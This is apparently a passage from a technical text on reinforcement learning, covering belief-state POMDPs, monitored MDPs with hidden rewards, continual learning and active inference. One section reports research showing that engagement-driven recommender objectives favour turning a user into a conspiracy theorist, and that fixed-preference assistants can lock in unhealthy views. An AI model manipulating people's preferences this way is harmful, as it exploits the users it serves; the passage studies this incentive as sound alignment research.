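Kaelbling and colleagues' best-known example shows the same weakness. An agent faces two doors, one with a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the doors at random. In the best long-run plan they computed, the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is only 65% accurate, the difference has to be five.

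With the shortcut, the agent opens a door as soon as it is 90% sure, because from that point opening earns more on average than the −1 for listening, and the shortcut assumes the same future rewards after either action. At 65% accuracy, a difference of four makes the agent 92% sure, so it opens too early. Opening a door makes all the evidence so far useless, while listening adds to it, and the shortcut doesn't account for this.

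### Beliefs as states

A POMDP can be turned into an ordinary MDP by treating the belief itself as the state. The next belief depends only on the current belief, the action and the observation, and the current belief and action determine the probability of each observation. The process over beliefs is therefore Markov. Its reward is the average of the original reward under the belief,

$$\rho(b, a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s, a).$$

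If the agent computes its beliefs from a correct model, an optimal policy for this belief MDP is also optimal for the original problem, because knowing the full history as well as the current belief would not improve the agent's choices.

Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the reward looks odd, since the agent seems to earn it just for believing that it is in a good state. But with a correct model, the agent can't make itself more confident at will. If it is 80% sure of being in a good state, it is in one 80% of the time. The belief MDP also needs no curiosity bonus to make listening for the tiger worthwhile, because listening leads to beliefs from which the agent can earn more reward.

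The drawback of using the belief as the state is that it is continuous. The recycling robot has two hidden states, but its belief can be any number between 0 and 1. The whole history could be used as the state instead, and it is trivially Markov because it leaves nothing out. This doesn't require a list of hidden states, but with three actions and two gauge readings there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps. A learner would almost never see the same one twice, so it couldn't estimate a history's value by averaging. Beliefs are more compact because many histories lead to the same belief. In the tiger problem, for example, the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts.

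### What an exact solution costs

Exact methods exploit the shape of the value function. With a fixed number of steps left, the agent's plan is a tree that specifies an action, then a further action for each possible observation, and so on. A tree's expected return is the average of its returns in the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities under the belief. Plotted against the belief, it is therefore a straight line, or a flat surface if there are more than two states. The best achievable value at each belief is given by the highest line or surface at that point.

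With three actions and two observations, the number of trees grows from 27 for two steps to more than 14 million for four. Most are not the best choice at any belief, so an algorithm can discard them. In the two-step tiger problem, only five of the 27 remain. But Kaelbling and colleagues' method, the *witness algorithm*, became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations. They got a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states by approximating the values and concentrating on beliefs that came up often in simulation.

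Results in complexity theory suggest that this difficulty is at least partly inherent in the problem. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the state is hidden. This makes it as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and probably harder than the NP-complete problems. Fully observed MDPs can be solved in polynomial time. Restricting the search to policies with a short description helps somewhat, but *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that the problem is still complete for NP^PP, a class that contains NP.

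Over an infinite horizon, no algorithm can decide for every POMDP whether some policy achieves a given value. But discounting makes distant rewards negligible, so an algorithm can approximate the best value to any desired accuracy. For the recycling robot, ignoring rewards after step 80 changes any policy's value by less than 0.01. Such an approximation still can't settle a question that depends on the exact value.

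### What the designer still has to supply

A POMDP drops the assumption that the agent sees the state but keeps most of the others. The designer still draws the boundary between agent and environment, supplies a scalar reward and fixes the transition probabilities. A change in the environment's rules can be treated as another hidden state if the designer includes it. Unlike a fully observed MDP, the model also needs a complete list of the hidden states and the probability of each observation in each of them.

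Mistakes in the gauge's assumed accuracy or in the model's set of states can change what the robot does. If the gauge is actually right only 70% of the time, the probability that the battery is low after the first reading is 0.37 instead of 0.59, and even the shortcut then recommends searching. A missing state is worse, for example when the gauge has jammed and always reads low. A robot whose model has no state for a jammed gauge treats each reading as new evidence. If it keeps waiting, its belief that the battery is low rises from 0.59 to 0.89 to 0.98, whatever the battery's actual level.

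Kaelbling and colleagues assume throughout that the model is correct and leave the problem of learning one to other work. They mention that an agent could first estimate a model from its data and then solve it, or could learn the model and the policy together. They see a potential advantage in learning both together, since the agent could then leave out distinctions that don't affect how it should act.

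### Rewards the agent doesn't see

The recycling robot could plan without seeing a reward because its designer had supplied the table of rewards for every hidden state. A learning agent has no such table, so it normally relies on receiving the reward after every action, even in a POMDP. The agent can also use that reward to help infer the hidden state. For example, when the robot receives a reward of −3, it can infer that someone has just rescued and recharged it.

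*Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that see the state but don't always see the reward. Its example is a household robot whose owner tells it when it has done something well or badly. If it spills water while the owner is out, it gets no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. Modelling the owner's later complaint as a delayed reward would make the reward depend on the history, unless the state recorded every spill. And if the floor dried before the owner came home, there would be no complaint.

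They split the model into an environment and a *monitor*, each with its own states, actions and rewards. The environment produces a reward $r^e$ on every step. The monitor determines whether the agent sees that number or a blank, and it produces a reward $r^m$ of its own, such as the cost of running a camera. The agent's goal is to maximize

$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}(r^e_t + r^m_t),$$

including the environment rewards it never sees. Switching off a camera therefore can't improve the agent's score for a spill. Everitt and colleagues wanted the same separation between the intended reward and the number the agent receives, but in their setting the number could be false. Parisi and colleagues' definition allows for false reports too, but their convergence theorem assumes a *truthful* monitor, which shows either the true reward or nothing.

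A learner can still go wrong if it counts an unseen reward as 0. Suppose an agent moves between three places, A, B and C. A round trip between A and B earns −10 one way and +2 the other, and a round trip between B and C earns −1 and +1. The agent sees a reward only if it asks, and asking carries no penalty. If it counts unseen rewards as 0, it will ask only in the directions with positive rewards. The trip between A and B then appears to earn 2 and the trip between B and C appears to earn 1, so the agent chooses the trip between A and B, which actually loses 8 each time.

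### Five ways to treat a blank

Parisi and colleagues tested five variants of Q-learning on a 3×3 grid. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and each monitored step gives −0.2. In the *Simple* grid, the agent can choose to observe the reward on any step. The *Penalty* grid adds cells that give −10. In the *Button* grid, the agent instead turns the monitor on or off by pressing a button in one cell. The best policy in every grid is to reach the goal safely with as little monitoring as possible. With a discount factor of 0.99, each variant settled on the same policy within 10,000 steps in all 100 runs.

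| What the learner does with a blank | Simple | Penalty | Button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Skips the update | fails | fails | fails |
| Keeps separate values for the two rewards and maximizes their sum | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Keeps separate values and puts the environment's first | optimal | optimal | fails |
| Fills it in with the average reward seen for that action in that cell | optimal | optimal | optimal |

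The first learner walked straight over the penalty cells without asking to see the reward. When it reached the goal, it asked for monitoring despite the negative reward for doing so. The second learned only from monitored steps, so it always asked for monitoring, and in the Button grid it moved at random whenever the monitor was off.

Both learners with separate values failed in the Button grid. One added its two sets of values together. In the starting corner, with the monitor on, one set favoured the safe route and the other favoured a shortcut across the penalty cells, because ending the run sooner would reduce the total penalty for monitoring. The sum favoured neither route, and the agent walked into the wall. The other learner, which put the environment's values first, reached the goal but never made the detour to switch the monitor off.

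The fifth learner succeeded because its estimate of a reward depends only on what happens in the environment. Once it has seen that a cell carries a penalty of 10, it applies that penalty whether or not the monitor is on. Parisi and colleagues prove that this method converges to an optimal policy in any finite problem if the agent can keep reaching every state, can eventually see every reward, and has a truthful monitor. It still learns more slowly than an agent that always sees the rewards, which learned up to twice as fast when the rewards were noisy.

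### Rewards that no one will ever show the agent

The second of these conditions is demanding, since a house may have rooms without sensors. For cases where an agent can never see some of the rewards, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, propose assuming that each of those rewards is as low as it could be and finding the best policy for that worst case. In their example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent never finds out which. It therefore chooses the gold, even if the treasure is there.

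This pessimism conflicts with the usual way of exploring. Many algorithms add a bonus to actions they have seldom tried, for example one proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ counts the rewards seen for that action. If an action's reward is never visible, $N$ never grows, the bonus never shrinks, and the agent keeps trying the action forever. But an agent that assumes the worst from the start may never try an action whose reward is merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm alternates between looking for rewards the agent hasn't yet seen and maximizing return while assuming the worst about those rewards. They prove that it needs at most a polynomial amount of experience, the first such bound for monitored MDPs, and report that it learns faster than earlier algorithms on more than four dozen benchmarks.

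If the lowest possible reward is −100, a robot that assumes the worst about rewards it can't see may refuse to enter any unmonitored room, however harmless. It could instead generalize from the rooms where it does see rewards, since a spill is presumably as bad in the garden room as in the kitchen. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, do this with function approximation, extending rewards from monitored to unmonitored states. But the monitor can't correct a wrong guess about an unmonitored room, so the method depends on the two kinds of room being alike.

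### Paying to see the reward

In *active reinforcement learning*, a simpler and older setting, the agent sees the reward for an action only if it pays a fixed cost. The agent has to decide when the information is worth the price. Suppose action A always earns 0.5. Action B either always earns 1 or always earns 0, with equal probability, and seeing its reward costs 2. With $n$ steps left, an agent that never pays expects $0.5n$. If it tries B once and pays to look, it can use the better action afterwards and expects 0.75 on each remaining step. Its net gain is

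$$0.25(n-1) - 2,$$

which is positive only if at least ten steps remain. In ordinary reinforcement learning, trying B would reveal its reward for free.

The calculation is easy here because one look tells the agent everything it needs to know. When rewards vary by chance, the value of one look depends on how many more looks the agent will take and how it will use the results. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, note that computing this value is intractable even when the agent repeatedly chooses among a few actions and the state never changes. They therefore propose and compare rules of thumb.

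The same trade-off arises when observing the state has a cost, as with a medical test. *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization* (Bellinger, Coles and colleagues, 2020) subtracts the cost of observations from the return. Its agent could choose when to measure, so it achieved a higher return after costs than standard Q-learning while learning about as fast.

Parisi and colleagues argue that hiding the reward is a different problem from hiding the state, since an agent that sees the state can still navigate and explore. The two problems are more alike for an agent that starts with probabilities for the possible reward functions, because the true reward function is then a hidden state that never changes, and each reward the agent sees is an observation of it. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) takes this approach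 when observing a reward carries a penalty, and relates the problem to MDPs whose states include the agent's beliefs about what it doesn't yet know. The agent can then evaluate observing the reward as it would any other action, but planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation.

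## Worlds that keep changing, and agents too small to learn them

The recycling robot can cope with an unreliable gauge because its world is *stationary*, meaning that the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time. Most learning methods depend on this because they average over past experience, which is a good guide only if those probabilities and rewards haven't changed.

Suppose a machine pays 1 on each of its first 100 trials and 0 on every trial after that. An agent can estimate the payoff by adjusting an estimate $Q$ after each payoff $R$:

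$$Q \leftarrow Q + \alpha\,(R - Q).$$

If the step size $\alpha$ is $1/n$ on trial $n$, then $Q$ is the average of all payoffs so far. If $\alpha$ is constant, each new payoff has the same influence and older ones fade. After 100 trials that each pay 1, the average is 1 and the estimate with a constant step size of 0.1 is almost 1. Ten trials after the machine stops paying, the average is still 100/110, or 0.91, while the constant-step estimate has fallen to $0.9^{10}$, or 0.35. If a second machine reliably pays 0.5, the agent with the constant step size will prefer it after seven failures, while the averaging agent will take about a hundred.

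The constant step size makes estimates less accurate in a stable world. Suppose the machine always pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. After 10,000 trials, the average of all the payouts has a typical error of 0.005. The constant-step estimate has a typical error of 0.11, which never shrinks because the estimate is always about as noisy as an average of 19 trials. If a second machine pays 45% of the time, an agent that uses constant-step estimates and keeps sampling both machines will rank them wrongly more than a third of the time. A step size of 0.01 would reduce the typical error to 0.035, but the estimate would then need 69 failures in a row to fall from 1 to below 0.5.

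In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) compared two forms of Q-learning on a grid that switches at random among ten versions with different walls and rewards, on average once every 1,000 steps. Over 250 runs, the form with a constant step size of 0.1 earned a higher average reward than the form whose step size shrank to zero. They call this result unsurprising because they built the grid so that no fixed policy stays optimal.

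### Where the change comes from

Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning*, classify changing environments by what changes and what drives the change. The transitions, rewards, observations and even the available actions can vary with time. The change is *passive* if it happens whatever the agent does, *active* if the agent's behaviour drives it, and *hybrid* if it is a mix of the two. For example, a battery changes passively if it ages on the shelf and actively if it wears out through use.

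A learner also needs some limit on how the rules can change. If they can become anything at any moment, the past contains no information about the future. One common assumption is that the rules drift slowly. For the recycling robot, the probability that a high battery stays high after a search starts at 0.8, and the robot's policy stops being the best one when that probability falls below one in nine. If the probability can fall by at most 0.001 a day, the policy remains the best for at least 688 days. Another common assumption is that the rules stay fixed for long stretches and then jump, as in the switching grid.

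Other learning agents are a third source of change. Suppose a predator guards one of two exits from a burrow, and the prey uses the left exit 80% of the time. Guarding the left exit succeeds 80% of the time. If the prey then learns to use the right exit 80% of the time, guarding the left exit succeeds only 20% of the time, although the burrow hasn't changed. If the prey stopped learning, the predator would face a stationary problem again, even if the prey still chose its exit partly by chance.

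Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, sort the ways of coping with this into five groups. The predator can:

- *ignore* the prey's learning and treat changes in its behaviour as noise;
- *forget* old experience, for example with a constant step size;
- *prepare responses* to a list of strategies the prey might use;
- *learn a model* of the prey as it goes;
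- use a *theory of mind*, which allows for the prey reasoning about the predator too.

Each method suits a different kind of opponent. Forgetting works if the prey adapts slowly, but a prey that changes abruptly can escape before the estimate adjusts. Prepared responses handle abrupt changes well if the new strategy is one the agent has prepared for.

### Adding a hidden variable

Some opponents seem to change even though their strategy is fixed. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the strategy *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. To a player who doesn't remember its own last move, tit-for-tat seems to switch between cooperating and defecting for no reason. If the state includes that move, the opponent's behaviour is predictable.

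The switching grid can be treated the same way. Its hidden variable is the current version, which has ten possible values and a fixed probability of changing, so the grid is a stationary POMDP. An agent with the right model can keep a belief state over the ten versions. Likewise, an agent that knew the first machine always pays when it works and never pays when it is broken would need one failure, instead of seven, to know that the machine had broken.

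Khetarpal and colleagues show that this device is completely general. For any environment whose transitions and rewards change with time, take the time $t$ as an extra hidden variable. The enlarged state $[s, t]$ then follows fixed rules, because the rule for Tuesday is the same rule whenever it is Tuesday the 4th of March. (They also claim the converse, that an observation and the time together always identify the state of a POMDP. This isn't true in general, since two robots whose gauges read low on their fifth step may have different amounts of charge.)

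Treating time as the hidden variable makes the world formally stationary but no easier to learn, because the agent never visits the same state twice and so has no repeated experience to average. A hidden variable helps if it takes a manageable number of values that recur, or if the world follows similar rules at nearby values. Khetarpal and colleagues still find the hidden-variable view useful for theory, because it gives the whole system well-defined long-term behaviour.

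### When the user's preferences change

A hidden variable can record what someone wants at each moment, but the designer still has to decide which of those wants should count. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, introduce the *dynamic-reward MDP* to study this choice. It adds a set $\Theta$ of cognitive states, which cover anything that affects a person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the transition rule

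$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

allows the system's actions to change the person as well as the world.

In their main example, a system can show a user a conspiracy theory or do nothing. In his natural state, the user values seeing one at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values seeing another at +100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose doing nothing is always worth 0, the user starts in his natural state, and the run lasts ten steps.

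| Whose evaluation counts | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The user's at each moment | 800 | 0 |
| The user's at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| The user's at the end | 1,000 | 0 |

The first row is the *real-time* objective. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on engagement implicitly use it, since each click reflects the user's state when he clicks. In any run longer than two steps, this objective favours turning him into a conspiracy theorist. A system that considers only the next step would not try to change him in this example, but Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence people.

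Judging everything by the user's starting state gives the *initial-reward* objective. It protects this user, but it would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he had started as one. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. One of their examples is a therapy chatbot whose reward model reflects what a patient endorsed on the first day, including unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences would push him to become a poet anyway.

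Everitt and colleagues' grid of rocks and diamonds involves a similar choice, because an agent there can judge the future by its current reward parameters or by later ones. But the designer intended one setting of those parameters, and so could tell which agent had gone wrong. Here the parameters represent the user's mind, and the model has no intended setting for them. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

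The same values could also describe someone who dreads exercise until she has tried it, and many people would then welcome the influence, so the numbers alone can't resolve the ambiguity. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each one either encourages influence people may not want or is so restrictive that doing nothing is the only optimal behaviour in many settings. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

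### Change that depends on memory

Whether a world seems to change can also depend on how much the agent remembers. Suppose a machine pays on 100 trials, fails on the next 100, and repeats this cycle forever from a random starting point. An agent has to predict whether each trial will pay. If it can count to 200, which takes eight bits of memory, it will always be right once it has seen the first switch. An agent that remembers only the last outcome can predict that it will repeat, and is wrong once in every 100 trials. One that settles on a single prediction is wrong half the time.

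Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, turn this into a definition. They take the underlying picture from *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2022), in which Dong, Van Roy and Zhou study reinforcement learning with *agent states*. An agent state is the limited summary of its history that an agent stores and acts on. The agent computes each new summary $U_t$ from the previous one and the latest observation $X_t$, and the summary can hold at most $c$ bits of information about the history. The number $c$ is the agent's *capacity*. A world is non-stationary *with respect to an agent* if the quantity

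$$\mathbb{I}(X_{t+1};\, X_{t+2:\infty} \mid U_t)$$

doesn't die away over time. This measures how much the next observation reveals about the later future beyond what the agent's summary already contains. It falls to zero for the agent that counts. For the agent with one bit of memory it never does, because each switch tells that agent something it didn't know.

An agent with a small memory doesn't always benefit from learning endlessly. Suppose an agent can store ten tosses of a coin with an unknown but fixed bias. The first ten tosses are as informative as any later ten, so the agent loses nothing by keeping those ten and never updating its memory. Kumar and colleagues therefore count forgetting as a loss only if the forgotten information would have helped to predict the future. They prove that an agent's total prediction error is the sum of this loss and *implasticity*, the useful information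 in new observations that the agent fails to take in.

### What it means never to stop learning

Abel and colleagues define *continual reinforcement learning* as any problem in which the best agents never stop learning. They start with a set of simple behaviours, called a *basis*, and a learning rule that chooses one member of the basis after each history. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member.

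For the machine with the 200-trial cycle, the basis might contain two behaviours, "always predict a payoff" and "always predict a failure". The best agent switches between them every 100 trials forever, so the problem is continual. The agent with one bit of memory also keeps switching, so it is a continual learner. If we add the behaviour "predict whatever happened last" to the basis, this agent matches a single behaviour in the basis from its first prediction onwards. It then counts as never having learned, even though its predictions are the same.

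Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, a change of basis can always turn a continual problem into a non-continual one. They argue that this doesn't make their definition empty, because practical limits constrain the basis. For a designer who builds a neural network of a certain size, the natural basis is every possible setting of its weights, and the learning rule is gradient descent. This reply works for engineering. It also means that watching an agent's behaviour isn't enough to tell whether it is still learning, because one must also know how its designer divides it into a fixed part and a changing part.

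### Judging an agent in a world that never repeats

Researchers normally test an agent by training it, freezing its policy and measuring its average return over many fresh runs, which makes little sense if learning never ends. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that this practice belongs to a set of habits that support one another: the MDP, the search for an optimal policy, the expected sum of rewards as the measure of success, and test environments that restart. Outside a simulator, an agent usually can't restart the world, and they give the example of a reader, who can never return to the state they were in before reading a sentence.

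They replace the MDP with an environment that may depend on the entire history in any way at all. They keep the reward, assuming a goal that satisfies the five axioms behind the Markov Reward Theorem. Instead of comparing the agent with an optimal policy, they ask whether it would have done better to change its own behaviour systematically, in the situations it actually encountered. For a change $\phi$, such as always using one particular policy, the agent's regret after $T$ steps is

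$$\rho_T(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t, \phi] - \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid h_t]\Big),$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$ and $G_t$ is the discounted return over a limited horizon from there. An agent is *hindsight rational* for a set of changes if its regret for each of them shrinks to zero, or below, in every environment.

How demanding this test is depends on the policies in the comparison. Suppose machine A follows the 200-trial cycle, machine B pays exactly when A fails, and the agent always plays A, earning 0.5 per trial. Always playing B would also have earned 0.5, so in this environment the agent has no regret about either fixed choice, although it has learned nothing. It would fail the test in an environment where only B pays. The policy "repeat a choice that paid and switch after one that didn't" would have earned 0.99 per trial when judged one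 step ahead, so if the comparison includes it, the agent's regret is 0.49 per trial. The test also depends on the agent, because a policy can respond only to what the agent's state records.

Bowling and Elelimy reply to three objections to judging an agent by its regret. The first is that the agent can't observe what would have happened under a different policy. They reply that if its own choices are random enough, it can estimate this by reweighting the results it did get. The second is that a different policy would have led to different situations, but they deliberately judge the agent only on the ones it reached. They accept the third, which is that regret can't rank two agents because each faces its own series of situations.

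Because the measure judges only the situations that the agent reached, an agent can make a bad, irreversible decision and still count as hindsight rational. Suppose a robot enters a cellar whose door locks behind it, and then acts as well as it can inside forever. The decision to enter counts in only a few of the situations, so its share of the average shrinks towards zero and the robot is hindsight rational. Bowling and Elelimy propose the measure for checking whether an agent adapts well, and acknowledge that researchers may still need expected return to compare agents. Their paper contains no algorithm or experiment, and they leave the design of suitable test environments to future work.

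### The big world hypothesis

An obvious response to the 200-trial cycle is to give the agent eight bits of memory. More generally, if agents have to keep learning only because they are small, making them larger might remove the problem. This has happened with some tests. Kumar and colleagues note that in existing benchmarks, extra capacity soon stops helping because there is little left to learn.

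The *big world hypothesis*, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed in 2024, holds that the real world is much larger than any agent in it. The agent may be unable to store the best fixed solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to suit its current circumstances. Kumar and colleagues describe worlds in which more capacity always helps. In the simplest of them, the smallest achievable prediction error is proportional to $1/c$, where $c$ is the agent's capacity, so ten times the capacity cuts the error to a tenth, and no finite capacity eliminates it.

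*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) attributes the agent's limit to its position inside the world. Earlier work usually imposed a limit from outside, which seemed arbitrary and ruled out the improvements that machine learning gets from larger models. Lewandowski and colleagues instead place the agent inside a computer that can run any program. The agent can be as large as its designer likes, but it is always a finite part of something larger.

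Their example of such a computer is the Game of Life, the grid of cells in which Orseau and Ring also placed an agent. The grid is infinite, but only finitely many cells are on at any time. Each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its eight neighbours. Its value two steps ahead depends on a square of 25 cells, and its value ten steps ahead on a square of 441. Predicting a single cell further ahead therefore requires information about more of the grid.

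The agent is an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many internal states, which occupies some of the cells. Some cells hold its input, others hold its output, and the rest hold its memory. The proof that it faces a POMDP has three steps:

1. Choose a number of time steps $k$ such that anything outside the memory that can affect it within $k$ steps lies in the input cells. The grid's rule then determines the new memory from the old memory and the input.
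2. The same $k$ steps also determine the output from the memory and the input. This makes the automaton a policy with a memory.
3. Treat the whole grid as the hidden state, the output cells as the action and the input cells as the observation. The grid's rule supplies the transitions, so every part of a POMDP is present.

The POMDP has infinitely many states, but each has only finitely many cells that are on, so the states are *countable*, meaning they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

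The result recovers the standard diagram of agent and environment from a world with no built-in boundary. But the agent isn't free to choose its actions, because the grid's rule determines every one, as it did for Orseau and Ring's agent.

The automaton's ten memory cells hold two values each, which gives it 1,024 possible configurations. If its input stays constant, it must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, while the grid around it can run processes that never repeat. A larger automaton can go longer before repeating, but scaling up doesn't remove the limit. No agent can therefore hold a complete model of a world like this. Whether that matters depends on the task. An agent can learn noughts and crosses perfectly, for example, however large the universe is.

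### Interactivity in place of reward

Lewandowski and colleagues therefore need a task for which more capacity always helps. They drop external reward and propose that the agent maximize *interactivity*. Its definition uses algorithmic complexity $\mathbb{K}$, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. If $b$ stands for the agent's behaviour, meaning its inputs and outputs, its interactivity is

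$$\mathbb{K}(b_{\text{future}}) - \mathbb{K}(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}}).$$

The second term is the length of the shortest program that can also read the agent's past behaviour. An agent that always outputs 0 scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that outputs coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the past. They prove that the highest possible score grows with the agent's capacity.

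They also propose, as a philosophical thesis, that interactivity measures the capability for continually adaptive behaviour. A simple case counts against this. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and recites them repeatedly, whatever its input. The shortest program for its next 1,000 outputs is about 1,000 bits long, but if the program can use the agent's past outputs, a short instruction to copy them is enough. The agent therefore has an interactivity of nearly 1,000 bits, close to the most that its memory allows, but it never adapts.

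No program can compute algorithmic complexity in general, so the learning algorithm uses prediction errors instead. The agent predicts its own future behaviour with two copies of a predictor, one frozen and one that keeps learning. Its score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. In a simplified version, the predictor is a single number that starts at 0 and, in the learning copy, moves halfway towards each action it sees. If the next four actions are all 1, the frozen copy's total squared error is 4 and the learning copy's is 1.33, so the score is 2.67. Once the agent has learned to expect 1, repeating it scores almost nothing, so the agent has to do something new to score well. Switching randomly between 1 and −1 doesn't help, because the learning copy then does worse on average than the frozen one.

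Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent with this objective does worse if it stops learning. This follows largely from how the score is defined, because if the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the difference is zero.

Their experiments use no external environment. The agent sees only its previous action, which is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a neural network turns that list into the next action. At each step the agent simulates ten actions ahead, computes the score and adjusts the network to raise it. Networks with a standard nonlinear component, the ReLU, soon lost their ability to score well, and their actions had no predictable structure. Networks without it, called deep linear networks, kept their scores up by producing a slowly changing wave. Adding layers to the linear networks raised their scores a lot, while widening the layers helped only a little.

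The networks had at most four layers. Lewandowski and colleagues warn that optimizing through ten simulated steps can make training unstable, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of network. They speculate that an agent able to sustain a given level of interactivity could also learn any behaviour of equal or lower interactivity, including behaviour that maximizes reward. The experiments can't test this, because the agent receives no reward and has no outside world to learn about.

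## Active inference in a maze, with preferred observations in place of reward

Active inference also uses no external reward. It instead represents an agent's goal as a *preference prior*, a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to whatever the agent seeks. A hungry animal's preference prior might give observing food a probability close to 1, and the animal then acts to make its observations match the prior. Karl Friston and other neuroscientists developed the theory to explain how brains perceive and act, and researchers now also use it to design artificial agents.

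### Fitting beliefs to observations

An active inference agent has a *generative model*, which describes how hidden states produce observations. It is usually a POMDP without the rewards. When the agent observes $o$, it looks for a belief $Q(s)$ about the hidden state that minimizes the *variational free energy*:

$$F = \sum_s Q(s) \ln \frac{Q(s)}{P(o, s)} = D_{\text{KL}}[Q(s) \,\|\, P(s \mid o)] - \ln P(o).$$

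The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}[Q \,\|\, P] = \sum Q \ln (Q/P)$ measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when they are equal and otherwise positive. The second term, $-\ln P(o)$, is the *surprise*, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. The surprise doesn't depend on the belief $Q(s)$, so $F$ is lowest when $Q(s)$ is the distribution given by Bayes' rule.

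The recycling robot with the unreliable gauge initially believed its battery was low with probability 0.2. The gauge then read low, which had a probability of 0.29, so the surprise is 1.24. If the robot keeps its old belief, $F$ is 1.55. If it updates to the Bayesian answer of 0.59, $F$ falls to its minimum, 1.24. In a model this small, the robot can just apply Bayes' rule directly. Free energy is useful in large models, where the exact answer takes too much computation and the agent has to search for the best belief of some simpler form.

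$F$ can also be written as

$$F = D_{\text{KL}}[Q(s) \,\|\, P(s)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln P(o \mid s)],$$

which is the cost of moving away from the prior belief minus how well the new belief explains the observation.

### Scoring a plan

To act, the agent has to judge observations it hasn't made yet. It usually compares plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. (The active inference literature calls them policies, but unlike a policy in reinforcement learning, a plan doesn't respond to what happens along the way.) For a plan $\pi$, the model predicts states $Q(s \mid \pi)$ and observations $Q(o \mid \pi)$. The *expected free energy* of one future step is

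$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln \tilde P(o, s)],$$

averaged over the predicted states and observations. Here $\tilde P(o, s) = \tilde P(o)\,Q(s \mid o, \pi)$ combines the preference prior $\tilde P(o)$ with the belief the agent would hold after seeing $o$. Substituting this gives the first standard way to split $G$:

$$G(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}[\ln \tilde P(o)] - \mathbb{E}[\ln Q(s \mid o, \pi) - \ln Q(s \mid \pi)].$$

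The first term is large when the plan leads to observations the agent doesn't prefer. The second subtracts the *information gain*, the average divergence between the agent's beliefs after and before the observation. An agent that minimizes $G$ therefore seeks observations that are preferred or informative, ideally both.

By Bayes' rule, $Q(s \mid o, \pi)/Q(s \mid \pi) = P(o \mid s)/Q(o \mid \pi)$. Using this in the second term gives the other split:

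$$G(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{\text{KL}}[Q(o \mid \pi) \,\|\, \tilde P(o)]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s \mid \pi)}\,H[P(o \mid s)]}_{\text{ambiguity}}.$$

*Risk* is the mismatch between what the agent predicts and what it prefers. *Ambiguity* is the average entropy $H$ of the observation given the state, or how uncertain the observation would be even if the agent knew the state. The standard method sums $G$ over the steps of a plan.

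### Guessing or reading the cue

Active inference is usually tested in a T-shaped maze. In the version described in *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023), an agent can stay at the start, enter the left or right arm, or visit a cue. Each arm is equally likely to be the good one, which gives food with probability $\alpha$, while the other gives food with probability $1-\alpha$. The cue always points to the good arm. The agent also sees a pointer at the start, but its direction is random.

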